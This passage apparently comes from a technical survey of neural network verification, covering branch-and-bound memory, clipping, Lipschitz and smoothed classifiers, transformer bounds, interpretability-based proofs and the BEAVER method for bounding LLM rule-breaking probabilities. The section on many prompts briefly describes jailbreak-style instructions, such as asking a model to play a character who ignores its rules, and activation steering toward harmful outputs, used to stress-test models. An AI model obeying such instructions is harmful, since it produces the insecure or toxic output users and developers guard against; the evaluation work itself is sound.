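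Once branch and bound begins, the weights account for little of the memory used. The verifier stores an adjustable slope for each neuron and keeps separate copies for every case in progress and every output it bounds. The 256×6 classifier has about 1.5 megabytes of weights, but its slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes with 4,096 cases in progress. Dividing the weights saved no memory and added about 4 megabytes of overhead. A small vision transformer with 0.3 megabytes of weights needed about a gigabyte of memory, and a CIFAR-100 network with 95 megabytes of weights needed more than four gigabytes for its slopes alone.

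A verifier can reduce this memory by working on fewer cases at a time. Going from 4,096 cases to 512 cut the peak for the 256×6 classifier from 1,537 megabytes to 212, but ten rounds of computation then covered only an eighth as many cases. The better solution would be to divide the slopes between processors too, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin leave to future work. They tested only two processors and reported memory but not running times, so it is unclear how long exchanging the weights takes.

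Their work also shows how easily such comparisons go wrong. In early runs, dividing the weights appeared to give a 27-fold advantage, but they then found that the single-processor version had been doing a different amount of work.

### Discarding what the verifier has already proven

Better algorithms can avoid cases altogether. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) uses information that a verifier normally throws away. A bound too loose to prove a property for the whole input set may still prove it for part of the set.

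In the small network, CROWN's first limit, x1 + 2, proves that y is at most 2.5 wherever x1 is at most 0.5. The verifier can discard that part, which is three-quarters of the square, and compute new limits only for the rest. Those limits are tight enough to finish the proof, as they were in the earlier proof that split x1, but this time the verifier does not have to split anything.

In general, the part that remains is not a box. Zhou and colleagues' "relaxed clipping" uses a short formula to replace it with the smallest box that contains it. The verifier then updates the limits of the hidden neurons by applying their existing linear bounds to the smaller box. In one example, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds to recompute the bounds from scratch.

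"Complete clipping" keeps the exact condition instead of the box. Like β-CROWN, it adds a multiple of the condition to each neuron's bound and chooses the multiplier that makes the bound tightest. With one condition, it finds the best multiplier by sorting a list of candidates, one per input. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with a leading linear-programming solver limited to ten steps. Their method took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for the solver, with similar accuracy.

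The table gives the number of cases in three competition benchmarks that verifiers usually handle by splitting inputs. LSNC is a set of neural controllers.

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million | 66.4 million (98 seconds) | 5.3 million (84 seconds) |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 2.6 million (150 seconds) | 1.5 million (169 seconds) |
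| NN4Sys | 4.4 million | 2.3 million (1,166 seconds) | 2.1 million (2,846 seconds) |

The number of cases is a poor measure of verification time unless the time per case stays the same. On LSNC, complete clipping left about a twelfth as many cases as relaxed clipping but took only 14% less time, because each case took about 11 times as long. On NN4Sys, complete clipping more than doubled the time.

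On the hardest problems, complete clipping saved more time than it added. Zhou and colleagues tested three control tasks in which the verifier must prove that an energy-like quantity falls at every step, so that the machine settles into a stable state. On the task for a four-rotor drone, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days. Relaxed clipping needed 58 hours and 2.6 billion cases, and complete clipping needed 22 hours and 1.1 billion. On a version with a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

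The gains on image classifiers were smaller. On the 2024 version of the CIFAR-100 benchmark, clipping raised the number of proofs from 121 to 131, out of at most 168 provable instances. On a small vision transformer, the share of instances verified rose only from 59% to 61%, but the average time per proof fell by half. These networks have thousands of inputs, so a single linear condition probably removes less of the input set.

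### Training networks for verification

A developer can train the network so that loose bounds are enough to verify it, instead of improving the verifier. Interval-bound training computes interval bounds on the network's scores over a box around each training image. It then takes the lowest score the bounds allow for the correct category and the highest they allow for each of the others, and adjusts the weights until the correct category scores highest even in this worst case.

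Two networks that compute the same function can have very different interval bounds. If a network computes 2·x1 by adding x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, its interval bounds are twice as wide as the true range, but if it multiplies x1 by 2, they are exact. Ordinary training does not favour either method, but interval-bound training favours the multiplication. It also adds a constraint on the weights, which may make the network less accurate on ordinary images.

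ReLU-stability training aims to directly reduce the number of cases a verifier has to check. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) identify the number of ReLUs that a verifier has to branch on as the main limit on the speed of exact verification. The training procedure can compute a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each ReLU's input, and add a penalty when the bounds have opposite signs. A ReLU only has to be stable, meaning always on or always off, within the box around each image. It can be on for one image and off for another, so the network as a whole need not become linear.

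*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) later pursued the same idea by training each neuron to behave consistently across similar inputs. In its comparisons, training on adversarial examples made networks more robust, but the share of properties that verifiers could prove fell as the allowed change grew. The consistency method kept more neurons stable, and verifiers could prove a larger share of properties, generally in less time. For one model with an allowed change of 0.3, however, the verifier could not confirm every property.

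Newer verifiers have not removed the need for such training. Zhou and colleagues tested one CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial examples. Their best combination of methods proved it robust to changes of up to 2/255 per pixel on 51.5% of test images. It could have been robust on at most 65%, so more than 13% remained undecided.

### Lipschitz networks

A developer can also choose an architecture that lets an image be certified with very little computation. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the most its output can change per unit of straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) that the input moves. Suppose a classifier chooses between two categories by the sign of f(x), and K is an upper limit on its Lipschitz constant. Then no change to x shorter than |f(x)|/K can alter the answer. If f(x) is 3 and K is 2, the answer is safe for every change shorter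 than 1.5. Once the developer knows K, certifying an image takes one forward pass, whatever the size of the network.

It is hard to find a value of K small enough to be useful. Multiplying the constants of the layers always gives a valid limit, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles x1 and halves x2, and the next does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but each layer has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. Over 20 such layers, the product exceeds a million, while the true constant is still 1.

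Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve every distance, so each has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, as does any product of them. But an ordinary training update usually makes an orthogonal matrix non-orthogonal. Earlier methods restored orthogonality with heavy computation, and most systems stayed at 32 million parameters or fewer.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, made the updates much cheaper. They multiply each matrix by a small rotation, approximate that rotation with a few terms of a series, and correct the accumulated error once per pass through the training data. This adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. They also replaced convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with simple shifts of the picture. They prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves every distance only if it shifts the picture, possibly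 with its sign reversed. (This assumes that pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite one.)

With these changes, Hu and colleagues trained networks with one and two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and is guaranteed to still classify correctly under the stated change.

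| Network | Parameters | Ordinary / certified, change up to 36/255 | Ordinary / certified, change up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet, with extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | Not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Certified networks have therefore reached billions of parameters, but size explains only part of the progress. For the smaller change, BRONet came within 0.5 percentage points of the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt with about 4% as many parameters, though it had additional training images. An older kind of Lipschitz network with 1.1 billion parameters certified only 23.2% of TinyImageNet images for changes of up to 36/255, while a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters certified 32.0%.

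Hu and colleagues also varied width and depth separately, using a subset of 400 ImageNet categories and input changes of up to 1. At 32 layers, quadrupling the width raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% and ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, then slipped to 26.8% with 128. Larger networks of this kind are no harder to certify and somewhat more robust, but the improvement is slow relative to their size, since quadrupling the width multiplies the number of parameters by about 16.

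Results are much better on easier images. A 512-million-parameter LipNeXt trained with extra generated images classified 92.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. It certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 36/255 and 55.8% for changes of up to 108/255.

The guarantees cover only small changes. In an image with 150,528 input values, a total distance of 1 allows every value to change at once by only about two-thirds of a brightness step. The architecture also shifts work from verification to training, and its accuracy is low. ImageNet classifiers without such constraints have exceeded 80% for years. A developer must choose the architecture before training and cannot add it to an existing network.

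### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier that can be run. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, and not to the original network.

Suppose each input value gets normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the winning answer with probability at least p > 1/2. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the smoothed classifier's answer then stays the same for every change to the input shorter than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). A normally distributed value has probability p of being below the mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. For p = 0.977, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.

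Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from samples. Suppose all n noisy copies of a photograph get the answer "stop sign". If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability p^n. The value of p for which p^n = 0.001 is therefore a safe lower limit, with at most one chance in a thousand of being too high. With σ = 0.5, the numbers are:

| Noisy copies | Lower limit on p | Certified distance |
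|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

Each tenfold increase in computation adds less to the certified distance. If all copies get the same answer, about 300 are enough to certify a distance of 1, but a distance of 2 requires about 218,000. If 1% of 10,000 copies get a different answer, the certified distance falls to about 1.1, and even an unlimited number of copies would raise it only to 1.16.

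Smoothing takes one forward pass per copy, so the computation it needs grows no faster with network size than that of a single forward pass. With 10,000 copies, it takes about as much computation as CROWN on a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units, and about a hundredth as much as CROWN on one with 100 layers of 10,000 units.

Hu and colleagues still think smoothing takes too much computation, because it needs thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image. Most published tests therefore cover at most 1,000 images. Hu and colleagues also object that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high where security requires an absolute guarantee, and that reducing it takes many more copies. In the example above, however, when all copies agree, cutting the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of copies needed for the same distance. The risk never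 reaches zero, and it applies to each image separately.

The change of classifier can matter more than the statistics. In the first section, adding a narrow spike to the small network raised its output to 4.1 at the input (0.55, 0). Suppose a classifier labels an input "safe" when that output is at most 2.5 and "unsafe" otherwise, so it labels (0.55, 0) "unsafe". With noise of standard deviation 0.1, at least 92% of noisy copies of this input miss the spike, so the smoothed classifier labels it "safe", with a certified distance of about 0.14. The certificate is correct for the smoothed classifier but doesn't cover the original network, so a user who wants the guarantee has to run the noisy copies in operation too.

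### Reusing a proof after a change

When developers update a network, a proof about the old version does not automatically cover the new one. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes a method meant to avoid starting again, which reuses the tree of cases that branch and bound built for the old network. The new search starts from a modified version of this tree and favours the kinds of split that worked well before.

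This is sound because a split such as "z1 is negative, or z1 is at least 0" covers every possibility whatever the weights are. Only the limits in each case need recomputing. The earlier proof for the small network had three final cases. Suppose an update changes z1 from x1 + x2 to w·x1 + x2, with w above 1. The highest limit in the three cases is then w + 1, so the old cases still prove that y is at most 2.5 for every w up to 1.5. Above 1.5 no proof could succeed, because the output at (1, 1) is w + 1, which exceeds 2.5.

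How much the weights can change before a proof fails therefore depends on the margins in its cases. The three cases originally gave limits of 2, which left a margin of 0.5. A case with a margin of 0.001 could fail after a tiny update, and the verifier would then have to split it further. No fixed percentage of weight change is safe for every proof, because the same change can affect one case greatly and another hardly at all. If the developer retrains the network from scratch, the old tree remains valid but is unlikely to save any work, because the neurons it splits on may now do something different.

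Other methods reuse different parts of a proof. According to *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026), an earlier method called FANC transfers bounds between approximate versions of a network. The 2026 method keeps the network fixed and varies the query. When the verifier finds that certain ReLUs can't all be on at once, it records that conflict for later queries. A conflict found for a large input set also holds for every smaller set inside it, which helps when a user checks many distances around the same image. The conflict might not hold after the weights are updated, since different weights could make the excluded combination possible.

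*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes saving unresolved cases from one query as the starting point for the next. This usually made verification much faster, but sometimes slowed it down, for instance when there were too many saved cases.

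## Transformers and language models: how far proofs have reached

Most of the networks in the previous sections pass images or sensor readings through ReLUs. Language models are transformers, which also contain attention layers. A transformer represents each token of a text, or each patch of an image, as a list of numbers. An attention layer computes three new lists from each one, called a query, a key and a value. It scores how much one token draws on another by multiplying the first token's query by the second token's key, number by number, and adding up the products. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The first token's output is the weighted average of all the values.

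### What attention adds for a verifier

In a ReLU network, each multiplication combines a fixed weight with one uncertain number. In attention, both numbers depend on the input when the layer computes the scores and again when it multiplies the attention weights by the values.

If a = x and b = 1 − x, where x lies between 0 and 1, then a + b is always 1. (The softmax weights of two tokens are related this way.) Intervals alone give the sum a range from 0 to 2, but CROWN's substitution gives exactly 1.

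If a = x and b = 1 − x, with x between 0 and 1, the product ab never exceeds 1/4. Interval arithmetic gives an upper limit of 1. Substituting the expressions for a and b removes only part of this error, because the verifier first has to replace the product with a linear upper limit. The tightest ones that hold for all a and b between 0 and 1 are ab ≤ a and ab ≤ b. Averaging them gives ab ≤ (a + b)/2 = 1/2, which is twice the true maximum.

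Splitting the range of x at 1/2 helps here. If x is at most 1/2, then a is at most 1/2 and b is at least 1/2, so (1/2 − a)(b − 1/2) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives ab ≤ (a + b)/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, the exact maximum, and the other half works the same way. But while a ReLU becomes linear after one split, a product stays curved however many times its range is split. The verifier can only keep halving the ranges until its bounds are tight enough, which may never happen if the property holds with no margin.

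The error also grows faster than for a ReLU. When a and b each have a range of width w, the linear limits can differ from the true product by up to w²/4. Doubling both ranges therefore quadruples the maximum error, while doubling a ReLU's input range only doubles its maximum error.

Softmax is also hard to bound tightly. With two tokens whose scores are 0 and s, the second token's weight is e^s/(1 + e^s). If s lies between −1 and 1, the weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives 0.10 to 1.99, although no weight can exceed 1. Writing the weight as 1/(1 + e^(−s)) avoids this, because s then appears only once. Even with the right range for each weight, intervals don't capture the fact that the weights sum to 1, so they allow both to be 0.73 at the same time. If both tokens have the value 10, the output is always 10, but the intervals give 5.4 to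 14.6.

Transformers also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's numbers from each of them and divides the results by their standard deviation. For the pair (t, −t) with positive t, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is t, so the output is always (1, −1). But if t lies between 0.1 and 1, dividing the interval for t by the interval for the standard deviation gives a range of 0.1 to 10 for the first output, even though it is always 1. The range becomes much wider when the standard deviation can be close to zero.

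Text adds a further problem because changing a token means replacing it with another, whose list of numbers may be very different, whereas a pixel can change slightly. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted synonyms, there are 6^20, or about 3.7 quadrillion, versions of the sentence, and every extra word multiplies that number by six. A verifier can enclose the lists for all the permitted words in a box and propagate bounds through the network, much as the safeNLP specifications enclose whole sentences. But the box also contains lists that belong to no word, so the proof may fail because of inputs that cannot occur. If the length of the text is unlimited, the general verification question is undecidable for idealised transformers.

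### Vision transformers in the competition

A vision transformer applies attention to patches of an image, which avoids the problem of discrete text. VNN-COMP includes a benchmark of two such networks, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team. Kaulen and colleagues give these details:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch size in pixels | 16 × 16 | 8 × 8 |
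| Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 59.8% | 62.2% |

The networks have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. The team kept them shallow and narrow because vision transformers are difficult to verify, and trained them mainly on adversarial examples. It also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which divides by fixed constants after training, so a verifier can treat it as another linear step.

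Each instance allows every input value to change by up to 1/255, or one brightness step. The team removed images for which an attack with 1,000 restarts found a counterexample or a CROWN-like method could prove the property. From the rest, it picked 100 images per network and set a limit of 100 seconds for each.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 instances (62.5%), PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. No tool found a counterexample. The 75 instances that α,β-CROWN left open may be true properties it could not prove, or false ones with counterexamples that neither the attack nor the verifiers found. The filtering removed easy proofs and easy counterexamples, so α,β-CROWN would probably settle more than 62.5% of ordinary images. The benchmark is also poor at exposing false proofs, because it contains few or no known counterexamples.

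α,β-CROWN solved a similar share of the CIFAR-100 instances (64.5%), although those networks have more than 30 times as many parameters. This suggests that attention makes verification harder for a given size, but the two benchmarks also differ in their images and training. Attention does not rule out large proofs when few inputs vary. Some of the cGAN networks, which have only five free inputs, contain vision transformers, and α,β-CROWN solved every instance of that benchmark.

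### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves claims about a small transformer's accuracy on all its inputs, whereas robustness proofs cover one input and its close neighbours. The researchers first worked out how the network computes its answers, a kind of reverse engineering called mechanistic interpretability, and then used that knowledge to shorten the proof.

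The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention layer with a single head, represents each token with 32 numbers, and has no ReLUs or layer normalisation. It has about 8,300 parameters, judging by the dimensions that Gross and colleagues give. They trained 151 such networks from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy, and tested the approach on another 604 networks with different sequence lengths.

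Each proof establishes that a network answers correctly on at least a certain share of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. It consists of a theorem that a particular program returns a valid lower bound on accuracy whatever the network's weights are, and a record of running that program on one network. The record accounts for almost all of the length, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

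The simplest program runs the network on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations. Gross and colleagues could feasibly do this only for sequences of up to four numbers, because each extra number means 64 times as many inputs.

To find a shorter proof, they examined the weights of one network by hand and then confirmed the same pattern in all 151. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 on average each time the number increases by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the sequence (11, 11, 11, 12), 12 therefore gets about 53% of the attention, even though 11 appears three times. The position of a number hardly matters. The attention layer then copies to the output the number that gets the most attention. A direct path from the last number to the output has little effect.

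The first shortcut relies on attention computing a weighted average. Take the sequence (3, 5, 12, 10), where 12 is the largest number and 10 is the last. If the network is right on every sequence that keeps the 12 and the final 10 but contains only one other number, 3 or 5, it is also right on (3, 5, 12, 10). The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, of which there are at most 64³, or 262,144, along with their possible arrangements. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It uses about 34 million operations, roughly four million times fewer than running the network on every input.

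Still shorter proofs avoid going through all combinations of three. A number far below the largest gets so little attention that the program can assume the worst case for its contribution instead of checking each such number separately. Gross and colleagues combined this idea with other simplifications in 100 ways, bringing the total to 102 strategies. The table gives the average lower limits for some of them.

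| Strategy | Operations, about | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick below | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with simplified attention scores and direct path | 2^21 | 61.0% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the errors | 2^22 (4 million) | 0.0003% |

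Shorter proofs generally prove less. The sub-cubic proof takes one-sixteenth as many operations as the cubic proof, but the accuracy it proves is 25 percentage points lower. The networks are the same in every row. Proven accuracy falls because the program counts a sequence as wrong whenever it cannot prove that the answer is right.

The averaging trick doubled the proven accuracy without noticeably lengthening the proof. For example, a program might need a lower limit on y + (z − y), where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between −0.1 and 0.1. If it bounds the two parts separately, the first is at least 0 and the second at least −10.1, so the total is at least −10.1. This limit is far too low because it assumes that y is 0 in one part and 10 in the other. The second part varies a lot with y but hardly at all with z, so the program can move its average over z, which is −y, into the first part.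 The first part is then 0 and the second is z, so the total is at least −0.1, which is exact. Gross and colleagues used their knowledge of which quantities barely vary to decide where to apply the trick.

### What the human explanation contributes

These proofs remain sound even if the explanation of how the network works is wrong, because the theorem holds for any weights. The program would still return a valid limit, but probably a very low one. People can therefore use their understanding of the network to choose which calculations can safely be skipped.

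Gross and colleagues tried to measure this understanding by counting how many free numbers are still needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the structure that a proof assumes. Running every input requires no assumed structure and leaves about 2^30 numbers, one for each of 64 possible outputs on each input. The cubic proof leaves about 2^14, and the sub-cubic proofs about 2^12 or 2^13. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained. Sub-cubic proofs that treat the attention scores as depending only on a number's size tended to prove higher accuracy for networks that fit this description more closely. The relationship was loose, explaining about 41% of the variation for the strategy with the clearest trend.

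Gross and colleagues could not apply this approach to one part of the network. They could see that the attention layer copies numbers, but not how its matrices combine to do so. They found no way to bound this part with little computation, so they had to multiply the matrices out in full.

They also ran into a more general obstacle, which they call compounding structureless errors. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and replacing the finished table with its main pattern causes only a small error. Replacing each matrix separately would save more work, but the program then has to assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proven accuracy worthless.

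If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, they typically add up to about 10, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors don't build up across layers. If so, better interpretability would not fully solve the problem for deep networks. They suggest estimating the typical effect of the errors instead of bounding the worst case, though this would no longer be a proof in the usual sense.

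The number of operations the shorter proofs need still grows far more slowly than the number needed for exhaustive checking. In a network of the same design with 50,000 tokens and sequences of 1,000, the number of token pairs times the square of the length is about 2.5 × 10^15, compared with 10^4,699 possible inputs. However, the limit those operations produced might be zero. Gross and colleagues also say that they have yet to test larger networks with layer normalisation and ordinary hidden layers.

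*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) groups the 2024 work with two later papers, by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025), as a single methodology. It presents compact proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations found by other means. The proven limit measures how accurate an explanation is, and the length of the proof measures how simple it is. This use does not require large models, but a person or program must first supply an explanation.

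### Proofs about one prompt

For models with billions of parameters, researchers have had more success with a narrower claim about the probability that a response breaks a rule. A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt because it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. A separate program called an oracle checks whether a response breaks the rule, for example by searching for forbidden words or by running a classifier for toxic language.

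The possible responses form a tree that branches at every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 32 tokens, the tree has about 10^150 complete branches, however many parameters the model has. The probability of one response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so anyone with access to those probabilities can calculate it exactly.

Ordinary testing draws responses at random and counts failures. If 1,000 responses contain no failure, a standard statistical method gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the probability of failure, with 99% confidence. The lower limit stays at zero until a failure appears. A failure with a probability of one in a million could easily take a million samples to find.

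Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful responses and add up their exact probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the total probability of harm. For example, three different harmful responses with probabilities of 10, 4 and 1 in ten million give a lower bound of 15 in ten million. To guide the search, they compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless responses and push generation in the harmful direction. If this guidance works badly, the search finds fewer harmful responses and the bound is lower but still valid. Nazeri and colleagues report non-trivial lower bounds for state-of-the-art language models.

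A lower limit on harm can show that a model is unsafe for a prompt, but not that it is safe. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes both lower and upper limits. Its verifier keeps a list of partial and complete responses with their probabilities. At each step, it takes the most probable response. If that response is complete, the oracle checks it. Otherwise, the verifier runs the model once and replaces the partial response with all its one-token continuations.

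The worked example in the BEAVER paper is a made-up model that answers a request to list files with a computer command. The oracle forbids commands that delete files or change permissions. After eight runs of the model, BEAVER has found three permitted responses, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, and one forbidden response, with probability 0.09. The probability of a permitted response is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91, and the 0.33 between them belongs to responses BEAVER has not resolved.

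BEAVER can stop at any time and still return valid bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no verifier that extends one partial response per run can resolve everything above a given probability ε in fewer runs than BEAVER. The probabilities of all partial responses of the same length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of them can exceed ε. For responses of up to 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, this means fewer than 1,000 runs for each of 32 lengths, or fewer than 32,000 in total.

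The BEAVER evaluation covered five open-weight models and three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. The table shows two of the tasks: completing a program without a known kind of insecure code, and continuing a text without toxic language. A prompt counts as "risky" if BEAVER proves that more than 10% of the model's probability falls on violations, and as "safe" if it proves that at most 10% does.

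| Model | Code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The number in each name gives the model's approximate size in billions of parameters. Larger models did not leave more prompts undecided. The 70-billion-parameter model left the fewest on code and almost the fewest on toxicity. In bound propagation, by contrast, more layers and units loosen the bounds. BEAVER never has to bound what happens inside the network, because each run on a fixed text gives exact probabilities (apart from rounding), so size affects only the time per run.

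Each prompt took about two minutes. Wadhwa and colleagues processed 32 prompts at once and finished all 300 in under 25 minutes on one graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, or two for the largest model. On toxicity, BEAVER ran Llama-3.3-70B an average of 511 times per prompt and proved 279 prompts risky. A rival verifier that sampled whole responses and added up their exact probabilities needed 2,328 runs per prompt and proved only 34 risky. Sampling wastes runs because it often draws the same response again.

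The guarantee has other limits. A "safe" model may still break the rule in one response out of ten, which would be unacceptable for many uses. A stricter threshold would be much harder to meet, because proving that at most 0.1% of responses break the rule would require BEAVER to resolve at least 99.9% of the probability. Proving a prompt risky, by contrast, only requires finding violations that make up 10% of the probability. The guarantee also depends on the oracle, so a toxic response that the classifier misses counts as permitted. It covers only the model's unmodified probabilities, which many services adjust before choosing a token.

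Long responses are the greatest difficulty. If a model gives each token in a response a probability of 0.9, a response of 32 tokens has a probability of about 3%, and after 66 tokens the probability falls below 0.001, where BEAVER stops searching. With a probability of 0.5 per token, it falls below that threshold after ten tokens. For an answer of several hundred tokens, almost all of the probability could remain unresolved. Wadhwa and colleagues limited responses to 16 or 32 tokens and name longer ones as the next step.

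BEAVER partly gets around this for models that write out their reasoning before they answer, by sampling the long reasoning at random and applying its proof method only to the short answer that follows. In two such models, some of the sampled reasoning included a draft of secure code. For 22% of these samples from one model and 49% from the other, BEAVER proved that the final answer still had more than a 10% chance of being insecure, which reading the reasoning alone would have missed. But each proof covers only the answer that follows one sample of reasoning.

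### Claims about many prompts

Users can phrase the same request in many ways, so a proof about one prompt is of limited use by itself. To extend their results to more prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues combined 32 or 50 basic requests per task with 100 to 200 adversarial instructions for each, such as asking the model to play a character who ignores its rules. They then drew 300 of these combinations at random and verified each one.

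BEAVER proved Llama-3.3-70B risky on 155 of the 300 code prompts, or 52%. This implies, with 95% confidence, that the model is risky on at least 46% of all the combinations in the collection. For every model, the corresponding figure was at least 27% on code, and at least 42% on a task where the model could reveal real email addresses. The result for each prompt is proved, but extending the results from 300 prompts to the whole collection relies on statistics. The researchers chose the attacks in the collection, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use.

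A collection this small could be handled without the statistical step. Each task has at most 10,000 combinations, and at 300 prompts every 25 minutes, BEAVER could process them all in about 14 hours. This would give a deterministic count for a family of prompts, though some prompts would remain undecided.

Earlier certificates for language models were entirely statistical. Two 2024 papers by Chaudhary and colleagues, known as QuaCer, examined whether models understand facts and whether they give biased answers. These methods, and related ones for long conversations and software agents, sample prompts and responses or use randomised smoothing to compute a confidence interval for the failure rate. Methods that only sample responses don't need the model's probabilities, so they can also test models offered only as an online service. BEAVER needs those probabilities, so it works only for open-weight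 models or for developers checking their own models.

The table compares the claims by the inputs they cover.

| Work | Parameters | Claim | Inputs covered | Kind of guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 4 to 70 billion | Limits on the probability of breaking a rule | One prompt | Deterministic | About 2 minutes |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 4 to 70 billion | A minimum share of prompts is risky | A chosen collection of prompts | Statistical | Under 25 minutes |
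| Kaulen and colleagues | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same | One image and its close variants | Deterministic | Up to 100 seconds |
| Gross and colleagues | About 8,300 | Accuracy of at least 95% on average | All inputs | Deterministic | 34 million operations |

Llama-3.3-70B appears to be the largest language model for which anyone has proved a non-trivial deterministic claim. It has about eight million times as many parameters as the transformer whose accuracy Gross and colleagues bounded on all inputs.

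Model size probably doesn't limit proofs about single prompts. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would fill the memory of 25 of the processors that Wadhwa and colleagues used, but BEAVER would otherwise work the same way. The number of prompts is a much harder limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion prompts of just two tokens. At 12 prompts a minute, checking them all would take about 400 years.

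## Case reports: the work of specifying each property

Someone had to write an oracle that recognises insecure code or toxic language before BEAVER could bound the probability of either. Specifications for other verifiers take similar work, and several published examples show how people turn an everyday requirement into a formula.

### ACAS Xu: from "straight ahead" to five numbers

Katz and colleagues wrote ten ACAS Xu properties in 2017. Under property 3, the network must not answer "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards ours. The network receives only five numbers, so every phrase in this requirement has to become a numerical range.

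| Phrase | Physical range | Range in the file, about |
|---|---|---|
| Close by | Distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Straight ahead | Within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of our heading | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Flying towards us | Relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (177.6°) | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
| Our aircraft is fast | At least 980 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| The other aircraft is fast | At least 960 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |

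The last column differs because the networks expect rescaled inputs. For the distance, one subtracts about 19,791 feet and divides by 60,261.

The output condition is easy to get wrong. As Ladner and colleagues explain, ACAS Xu gives the advice with the lowest score, whereas most classifiers choose the highest. Specification files in the competition also describe a counterexample instead of the property. The file for property 3 therefore describes an input in the box for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the other four answers. Someone who mixed up lowest and highest would still produce a valid file, but the verifier would check the wrong property.

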